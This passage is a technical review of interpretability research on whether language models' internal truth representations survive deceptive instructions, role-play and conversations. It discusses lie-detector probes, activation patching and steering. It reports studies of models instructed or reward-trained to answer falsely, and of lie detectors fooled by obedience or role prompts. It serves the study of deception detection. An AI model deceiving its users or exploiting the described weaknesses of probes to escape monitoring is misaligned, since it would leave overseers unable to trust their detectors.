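Generic facts became reliably decodable around layers 24 to 26, a little over a third of the way through the network. The flip was present from those layers on and stayed fairly consistent. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker flip and the 4-billion version little change, perhaps because it processes long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so there was no reliable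 baseline for a flip.

### Deceptive instructions from layer to layer

Changing a single instruction is a simpler way to change the context. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as "True" or "False". The prompt asked for honest judgements, asked for deliberately wrong ones, or was neutral. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% with the honest prompt to 10% with the deceptive one, and its accuracy on negated statements fell from 93% to 32%.

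Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt at each layer, using the last token before the model's answer to predict the reply that the instruction called for. Under all three prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that the models preserve the fact and that later layers change only the output.

These accuracies don't show whether the model represents the fact or its coming reply. Under the deceptive prompt, the required reply is always the opposite of the truth, and swapping the two labels in a training set reverses a probe's weights without changing its accuracy. A new probe trained under that prompt would therefore succeed in either case. The weights would be more informative, because probes for the required reply should point in opposite directions under the honest and deceptive prompts if the model represents the fact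 in a stable way, and in the same direction if it represents the reply. Long and colleagues write that a single boundary predicts the required reply under all three prompts, which would be evidence that the model represents the reply rather than the fact.

The team also used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and compared each feature's average activity between prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages differed most between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close, with cosine similarities above 0.95. This shows where the instruction changes the activations, but averages can hide a reversal in how the activations represent truth. If one feature responds to true statements and another to false ones, and the instruction makes them swap, each feature's average stays the same when there are equal numbers of true and false statements.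 The features that changed most were often active almost only under one prompt, so they may simply reflect the instruction.

Yang and colleagues came closer to running the missing test by comparing truth directions under honest and lying prompts. They found a late reversal, which is consistent with a model that represents the fact first and the reply later.

A context might also rotate the truth direction without reversing it. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured, in four models, the angle between the "truth vectors" with and without a background passage. The angles were near 90° in early layers and smaller in the middle layers. In some cases they grew again in later layers, especially when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

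However, these angles do not depend on whether the statements are true. The study instructed the model to support or refute each statement, and defined the truth vector as the activation for the true response minus the activation for the false one. Relabelling a true statement as false would reverse this vector both with and without the passage, so the angle between the two vectors would stay the same. The study therefore shows how a passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a claim, which may not be a change in the truth direction.

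### When the true answer and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's predictions can reverse while the truth remains readable. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. Two letters, chosen at random for each trial, stand for the two values, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing a particular output letter. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

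With an ally, the true bit and the called-for answer are always the same. A probe trained on ally trials to read the truth therefore gets the same data as one trained to read the called-for answer, and ends up with the same weights. Those trials can't show whether the probe reads the truth or the called-for answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Let s be the probe's score, x₁ a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and x₀ one whose true bit is 0. If ties count as half, then

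AUROC for the truth = P[s(x₁) > s(x₀)]

The called-for answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so

AUROC for the called-for answer = P[s(x₀) > s(x₁)] = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the called-for answer always sum to one because their labels are opposites. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore the same result as one of 0.994 for the called-for answer, so we can't use it to tell which description of the probe is better.

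Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards. The model answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on new rival trials. Probes fitted to both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 at the same layer on the same test trials, so the true bit was still linearly readable.

The mixed probes also had roughly 700 training trials instead of 350. Without a comparison using equal amounts of data, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The prompt stated the bit, too, so the mixed probes may have read a retained copy of the input.

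To test whether the probe was just reading a copied token, Jayabahu ran a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model that only received instructions, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 in the original game. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied token. But in a repeat of this version, the lowest score for a probe fitted on ally trials was 0.374, and the model answered falsely on only about half of the rival trials. The near-complete reversal has so far appeared only when the prompt states the bit.

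### Why the reversal appears in later layers

The arithmetic behind the negation reversal also shows how a probe fitted on ally trials can reverse on rival trials without any change in the truth signal. Suppose an activation contains a truth signal and an answer signal at right angles to each other. The two agree on ally trials, as truth and matching do in plain sentences, so the probe uses both. They disagree on rival trials, where the probe still works if the truth signal is stronger but reverses if the answer signal is stronger. If half the training trials are rival trials, the answer signal agrees with the truth as often as it disagrees, so the probe gives it no weight.

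The change in scores across layers fits this explanation. In one training run, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and to zero from layer 29 onwards. The signal for the coming answer probably grows in layers closer to the output.

Two other models that Jayabahu trained, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, gave every rival the same bit regardless of the truth. Probes fitted on ally trials did not reverse in these models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The task still called for the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked only the called-for answer would have scored near zero. The probes that reversed in other models may therefore track the answer the model is about to give, which carried no information about the truth on rival trials in these two models.

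### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu compared 15 wordings of the game's instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, both by training a new probe for each wording and by using one frozen probe throughout. He trained the frozen probe on one wording and tested it on the other 14. He trained all the probes on ally trials and scored them on rival trials.

The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With one wording, both probes scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same set of rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The model's behavior doesn't explain the spread among refitted probes. Two wordings that both led to false answers on about 80% of rival trials gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

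The model with two signals shows how this can happen. Let both signals have strength 1, and take two probes with slightly different weights:

| Weights (truth, answer) | Ally scores for bit 1 and bit 0 | Rival scores for bit 1 and bit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1 and −1 | −0.2 and 0.2 |

The two probes give identical scores on ally trials. On rival trials with little noise, one has an AUROC near 1 and the other near 0. A small change in wording could alter the balance between the signals enough to move a refitted probe's AUROC on rival trials from near 1 to near 0, or the reverse. The range from 0.080 to 1.000 is therefore poor evidence that the wordings changed how the model represents the bit.

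A low score from a frozen probe can also mislead, because the information may still be linearly decodable. Mixed probes trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them unchanged to the version in which Gemma had to infer the bit. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Lampinen and colleagues report frozen probes, which test whether the old direction still works, and Long and colleagues report refitted ones, which test whether any linear direction works, so their results can't be compared directly.

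### Other properties that coincide with truth

Properties other than the called-for answer can also stand in for truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on datasets where truth conflicts with other properties. In one set, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply is either "(13)" or "[11]".

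On Llama 3.3 70B, two probes trained on true and false statements had AUROCs of 0.070 and 0.105 on this set, meaning they almost always scored the obedient answer higher than the true one. A new probe, trained with additional examples in which the instruction calls for the factually wrong answer but the labels still follow the facts, had an AUROC of 1.000. Its training data also covered one more topic, but the extra examples directly address the problem.

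von Klinski and colleagues also had models play 15 roles whose views contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. In one version of the test, the false answers followed the role prompt and the true ones followed the default prompt. A probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.901. When both kinds of answer followed the role prompt, it fell to 0.328, because the prompt no longer gave away the label. The new probe only fell from 0.980 to 0.976.

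Other properties probably confound probes too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's test sets, one each for obedience, likely wording and a role's stated beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role prompt.

The correctness of a model's answers can also coincide with the model's own judgement of them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled answers to mathematics and film questions from four models and asked each model whether its answers were correct. Lu computed a direction as the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then tested it in the other subject on correct answers that the model had rejected and incorrect answers that it had accepted. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked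 the accepted incorrect answers above the rejected correct ones.

Lu concludes that the part of the signal that transfers follows self-judgement rather than correctness. But the test cases include only those where the model's judgement was wrong. If that judgement is the model's best estimate of correctness, any probe that reads the estimate must fail on them. The result therefore shows that a correctness probe can fail to detect correctness that the model's judgement missed, but not that the model represents its judgement separately from its estimate of what is true.

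### What the conversation probe may have tracked

Including opposite-day examples in training separated truth from the called-for answer, but not from the apparent view of the speaker whose lines the model is producing. Someone playing opposite day gives wrong answers while still holding the right ones. The table shows when each property agrees with the facts:

| Situation | Called-for answer agrees with the facts | Speaker's apparent view agrees with the facts |
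|---|---|---|
| Training: ordinary question | Yes | Yes |
| Training: opposite day | No | Yes |
| Test: generic fact after the chakra conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Test: chakra question after the chakra conversation | No | No |

The speaker's view matches the facts in both kinds of training example, so the probe could have learned either one. A probe that tracked the speaker's view would still work on generic facts but give reversed results on questions about chakras, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Its output would also flip back and forth during an argument between two speakers. The researchers themselves favor the explanation that the representations follow the role the model is playing.

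The model may also draw ordinary conclusions from the text so far. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) probed sentences such as "The children are wet" after a description of children playing in water. The truth of this sentence depends on the context, so its score should change. The score could change because the model treats the description as true or because it evaluates whether the description is true. Schouten and colleagues also found that unrelated sentences and random characters affected the scores, so not every change reflects a sound inference.

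If Gemma treats the earlier claims in a conversation as true, it could infer from them that the chatbot has experiences. That would also explain why a story has less effect, since its claims aren't presented as facts. This account and the role account make similar predictions when the model's own character has made all the claims, but different ones for the two-sided argument. There, both positions stay in the text, but the margin changes with the current speaker, which favors the role account.

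### Evidence for a changed belief

A conversation can't erase a model's stored knowledge, because it doesn't alter the weights, but it could change what the model retrieves and relies on. A probe score alone can't show such a change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with behavioral tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and scored falsehoods that each figure would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. For comparison, they used falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

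A role prompt left the scores of the two kinds of falsehood close together, with only a small shift in favor of those the figure believed. The team also tested fine-tuning, with scores rescaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
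| More extensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs of the figure's era. In the last row, the rise in probe score was measured on falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other two numbers cover a wider range of false claims. The last row is the strongest evidence of a change in what a model treats as true, because the probe and both behavioral measures moved together. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

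The small effect of role prompts seems to conflict with the flips in conversations. Neither the model nor a lack of training examples that call for wrong answers can explain the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, and their new probe, like the probe in the conversation study, was trained on such examples. It never scored below 0.900 under role prompts in any of the three models they tested.

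Several other differences could explain the different results. The role tests used a one-line prompt and a single question, while the conversations ran for many turns. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe read the end of a full reply, while the conversation probe read the word "Yes" or "No". The role tests used only questions that the models consistently answered correctly by default, while Gemma got 22% of the chakra questions wrong before any conversation. Running both probes on the same conversations and questions would show which difference matters.

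The evidence from instructions also suggests that the model's reply changed rather than its belief. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit could still be decoded while the probe fitted in the ally condition reversed in late layers, and Yang and colleagues found a late reversal when models were instructed to lie. But reply preparation can't fully explain the conversation results, because the team had already supplied the answer that the probe read, and the flip appeared as soon as facts became decodable. That probe more likely tracked the speaker's view.

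The conversation study tested only probes trained outside the conversations, so it doesn't show whether a probe using another direction could still read the facts about chakras. Researchers could train a probe on many roles and conversations, with factual labels that vary independently of both the answer the role calls for and the speaker's view, then test it on a conversation left out of training. If the probe ranked true answers above false ones, that would suggest the model still represents the facts while playing the role. If it failed, researchers would need to test the same probe on those questions without the conversation, because the model may never have represented the answers clearly.

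## Evidence from interventions and small trained models

Probes can detect truth-related information at two token positions without showing how it got to both. The model may store the information at one position until a later step uses it, copy it to other positions, or compute it again from the original words. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing activations or attention while a model runs. They can also train a model small enough for them to work out what each weight does.

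### Copying activations from a true sentence into a false one

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it to decide where to probe. Their prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which made the last statement true. The experiment had three steps:

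1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the activation at every site.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token, then repeat with the next site.

In LLaMA-2-13B, patching had a strong effect at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the city name probably encode which city it is. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, because applying the model's output step to them gives words such as "true" and "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the activations at the end of the statement store its truth.

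The full stop played this role in LLaMA-2-7B and 13B. In LLaMA-2-70B, it did so for statements about cities but not for translations of Spanish words. The best position for a truth probe can therefore depend on the topic, even within one model.

Patching copies the whole activation, so it can't show which property changed the model's answer. The statements that Toronto is in Canada and that Chicago is in Canada differ in the city's name, the city's country, and whether they are true. If the activation at the full stop encoded only the city's country, and a later layer compared that country with "Canada", patching the activation would still change the answer.

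A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may have a backup route. Suppose the full stop holds a verdict, but the tokens after the statement could also compare the city and country themselves. Blocking attention from these later tokens to selected earlier ones would give the following results:

| How later tokens get the verdict | If they can't read the full stop | If they can't read the city and country |
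|---|---|---|
| They copy it from the full stop | Verdict lost | Verdict unchanged |
| They compare city and country themselves | Verdict unchanged | Verdict lost |
| They can do either | Verdict unchanged | Verdict unchanged |

In the last case, only blocking both routes at once would reveal that the model uses them.

### Shifting statements along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested truth directions by adding them to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracting them from those at the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. They took the directions from other datasets and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'."

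They measured the model's verdict as P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over statements, and calculated the effect on false statements as

effect = (false statements after the shift − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

For example, if the average verdict is 0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the shift raises the latter to 0.4, the effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The table shows some of the results:

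| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
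| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. The scaling of the shifts may explain part of this gap. If the logistic regression direction is at an angle φ to the difference of means, its shift moves activations only cos² φ times as far along the difference of means, or a quarter as far at 60°. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much the direction itself matters.

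The last two rows make the results harder to interpret. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text with no factual content moved false translations 70% of the way to "true" in the 13B model. In these translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so the experiment can't fully separate truth from plausibility. The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations, so repeating the experiment on them would be a good test.

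Marks and Tegmark also added the direction at several layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift may be several times the average difference between true and false statements. Later layers then receive activations that no real sentence would produce, and they may not respond as they normally do to the truth signal.

### Steering attention heads

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to individual attention heads while the model was writing. In LLaMA-7B, most of the truth-related signal was in the early to middle layers. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output of each one to

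new output = output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. The change was repeated for every token the model wrote. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller.

The directions came from the last token of complete answers, but they affected what the model wrote at every earlier token of a new answer. This is a kind of transfer across positions, measured by behavior instead of a probe score. However, the shift may just have made the model more cautious. A reply of "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less helpful. Comparing only the questions that the model answers both with and without steering would show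 how much of the gain comes from better answers.

They also found that a second direction, at right angles to the first, separated true from false answers better than chance. Steering along one direction leaves the other unchanged, so the two may then give conflicting readings, which they rarely would in ordinary text. *Represented but misread*, citing work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, warns that an intervention can change the output through a different pathway from the one it was meant to test.

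### Two routes to the truth signal at the answer

Probes for answer correctness work best at the exact answer tokens, but this doesn't show where the information comes from. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it comes from the question. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They call thepair "capital" and "South Carolina" the exact question tokens in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They used GPT-4o to find these tokens and the exact answer. They then trained probes just before the exact answer, at the exact answer and at the end of the response.

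For a probe at layer k, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens in layers 1 to k. This also kept tokens in between from picking up the information and passing it on. They called a case question-anchored if the blocking changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking random question tokens instead had little effect.

Two further experiments supported the division:

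- **Replacing the subject.** They took questions the model had answered correctly and inserted the subject of a different question. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases.
- **Removing the question.** They ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

If a probe at "Columbia" gives the same output without the question, it probably relies on something other than the fit between question and answer, such as how familiar the answer is. The model may have more information by the end of a response. In an example from the paper, the answer later mentions the South Carolina State House, so the model could check the claim from the answer alone.

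Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more often correct and involved better-known subjects than answer-anchored ones. They conclude that the truth signal depends on the question when the model has learned the relevant fact, and on patterns in the answer when it hasn't.

A single route could produce the same result, though. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and a probe classifies 80 of each correctly. If blocking the question makes the probe label every answer as wrong, the label changes only for the 100 answers it had labeled as correct. These would form the question-anchored group, and 80% of them would be correct, compared with 20% of the other group, even though the probe had used the question in every case. Comparing answers with similar original probe scores would rule out this explanation.

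Luo and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on sorting the cases this way. They measured how strongly each attention weight A from an answer token to a question token affected the probe's loss L, and found two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. However, their measure was

|A · ∂L/∂A| = |A · (p − z) · ∂s/∂A|

where s is the probe's raw score, p is its predicted probability and z is the correct label, 0 or 1. The factor p − z is near zero whenever the probe is right and confident. Some cases in the lower peak may therefore depend heavily on the question. Using the gradient of the score instead of the loss would avoid this problem.

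The division does help to detect errors. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from the original activations, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models for which the main results give figures. Luo and colleagues used it to choose between two specialized probes. In a second method, they used it to strengthen or weaken the answer's attention to the question. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

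| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes, combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| One probe for each group | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

The specialized probes beat two ordinary ones on all four datasets, so the groups differ in a way that helps detection. This doesn't establish two separate mechanisms, because how much the truth signal depends on the question could vary by degree.

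### Swapping activations between a base model and its post-trained version

Patching can also locate differences between two models. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock ran a base model and its post-trained version on the same prompt and copied activations from one to the other at the positions of the text itself, at the positions before or after it, or at the final position only. The swap is possible because both models have the same architecture and started from the same weights.

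One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last position of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but some of the models answered poorly. Converted to AUROC, their answers scored 0.71 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.27 for Apertus 1.5 8B. These scores rose to 0.99 and 1.00 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

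Fine-tuning also improved how well truth probes transferred to negated statements. In the two base models, probes trained on plain statements scored 0.18 and 0.16 on negated ones, probably because they detected whether the city and country matched. In the fine-tuned models, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 and 0.98.

To find where this improvement arises, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. The table shows how much of the improvement in OLMo 2's answers each swap transferred:

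| Layer (of 32) | Activations of the statement | Activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the improvement was in the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use it without fine-tuning. By layer 16, it had moved to the tokens after the statement. From layer 20 onwards, swapping the statement had no effect, while swapping only the final position transferred 89% of the improvement. We would expect this if the model computes something at the statement and then copies it forward. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so OLMo 2 can encode the negated statement differently before processing the question.

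In Apertus, by contrast, activations from the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while those from after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, activations from the statement transferred at most 45%, while those from the instruction and question before it transferred 90% at layer 16 of 48. In all four models tested this way, the improvement was at the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network, but it did not always begin at those positions.

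The results were closer to a simple division between text and answer when the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning made these judgements worse. At layer 16, copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model did not restore the lost performance, but copying the activations after the text restored it in both models tested. Consistent with this, probes transferred between the two versions lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the text positions, but 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the network.

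However, in the lower layers of Apertus, the activations at the text positions carried part of the difference between the two versions. The probes at these positions were also often at their maximum score, where small changes in the activations would not change the score. For truth, Laubrock probed only the last position, so there is no matching comparison between the statement and the answer position.

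Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 authorship judgements with random labels, mixed with ordinary conversations. Afterwards, probes transferred less well at the last position, with a loss of 0.86 in d′ on newspaper texts in the upper layers, but the model's answers on these texts hardly changed. Failed transfer at the last position therefore needs careful interpretation, because the activations there can change considerably without much effect on the answer.

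The swaps have limits of their own:

- **Unnatural combinations.** Some hybrids performed worse or better than both original models. When the base version of Apertus received the fine-tuned activations after the text at layer 12, its authorship judgements became much worse than those of the fine-tuned model.
- **Information already read.** Swapping the text at layer 16 may have no effect because later positions read the original text in lower layers. Swapping the text at all layers up to a chosen depth would address this, but Laubrock did not do so.
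- **Differences between directions.** In Gemma 3 4B, the post-trained statement activations transferred at most 19% of the improvement to the base model. But copying the base model's statement activations into the post-trained model removed nearly all of it. The statement activations were therefore necessary for the improvement but not sufficient.

### A one-layer model that learns to detect truth

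In a large model, researchers can only infer how the truth signal arises. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on data in which detecting truth is useful. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A true example might be "Paris France Rome Italy". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are chosen at random.

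If the first pair is false, the second attribute will be random too, so the model can predict better by checking the first pair. Without checking, it should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the others. If it does check, it can predict the correct attribute with certainty after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss by

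H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed a model with one attention layer, which gives equal weight to the current and all earlier tokens. Each token has its own entry in the activation vector, and there are separate entries for positions and for predicted tokens. In a simplified version of the solution the model learns, attention adds these contributions for the first pair:

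- "Paris" adds the prediction *France* and subtracts the entry for Paris.
- "France" adds the entry for Paris and subtracts the prediction *France*.

For a true pair, everything cancels. For the false pair "Paris Italy", the sum is

−Paris + Rome + *France* − *Italy*

which has a length of 2. A false pair therefore gives a longer vector than a true one, but length alone is not a linear signal. Layer normalization, the rescaling step in each layer, makes it one by dividing the vector by its length.

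At the attribute's position, the vector also has an entry of 1 for the token and an entry of 1 for the position. Attention gives each of the two tokens a weight of one half, so it adds half of the sum above. The resulting vector has a squared length of 2 for a true pair and 2 + 1 = 3 for a false one. After normalization, the position entry is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a false one. A linear probe can use this entry to separate true pairs from false ones.

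Before normalization, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones, because the vector is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "Paris France" and "Rome Italy" therefore have the same sum as those for "Paris Italy" and "Rome France". A linear probe gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false pairs, so it cannot score both true pairs above both false ones. For the same reason, a linear probe cannot combine separate signals for "match" and "not".

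Normalization also lowers the prediction loss. At the second subject, the vector is again shorter after a true pair than after a false one, so dividing by its length makes the prediction for the second attribute stronger after a true pair. After "Paris Italy Berlin", the model gives *France* and *Germany* equal scores.

In this construction, a probe can also fail to transfer between two positions that encode truth in the same way. A difference-of-means probe trained at the attribute relies on the entries for that position and for the attribute tokens, which are all zero at the second subject, so it would score exactly 0.5 there. A new probe trained at the second subject would work, because that position's own entry changes with truth in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues did not run this transfer test, but the result follows from their equations in this simplified case.

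### Computing truth again or copying it

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models with up to three layers in which the token vectors and attention could change freely. With 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. It began to encode truth linearly only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, it became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false pair. As in the simplified model, truth was linearly readable only after normalization.

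With one layer, the model can attend directly from the second subject to the first subject and attribute, and truth was easier to decode at the second subject than at the first attribute. With three layers, four of the five runs instead formed the truth signal at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject in the next layer. The remaining run used the same method as the one-layer model. Models with the same architecture and training data can therefore either copy the truth signal from an earlier position or compute it at the later one, depending on their random starting weights.

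Researchers can use these models to check how well transfer tests work, because the attention patterns show which strategy a model uses. They could train a probe at the first attribute, test it at the second subject in every layer, and compare the runs. If the transfer matrices looked alike for both strategies, researchers could not use similar matrices from large models to distinguish copying from recomputation.

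### How far the small model matches pretrained ones

The explanation requires false statements to occur together in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label did not happen. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, neither event happened, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This supports the assumption, although a report that an event did not happen is not the same as a false statement.

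Llama-3-8B also behaved as the explanation predicts. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability it assigned to the correct answer for a new item was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences and added it at every position in layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. Like the other steering experiments, this one shows that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't show how the model computed the answer.

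The simplified model detects only whether an attribute matches the one it has memorized. Its data contain no negation, so the results do not explain how larger models develop the truth direction that also works on negated statements. It also has no feed-forward steps, but Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases of training in small transformers that had feed-forward steps and were trained on English sentences.

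The match with a large pretrained model is weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% at training step 3,000 to 88% at the end. Over the same period, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. Both rose together, without the long delay seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia. Truth became readable gradually over many layers, so the model probably computes it differently.
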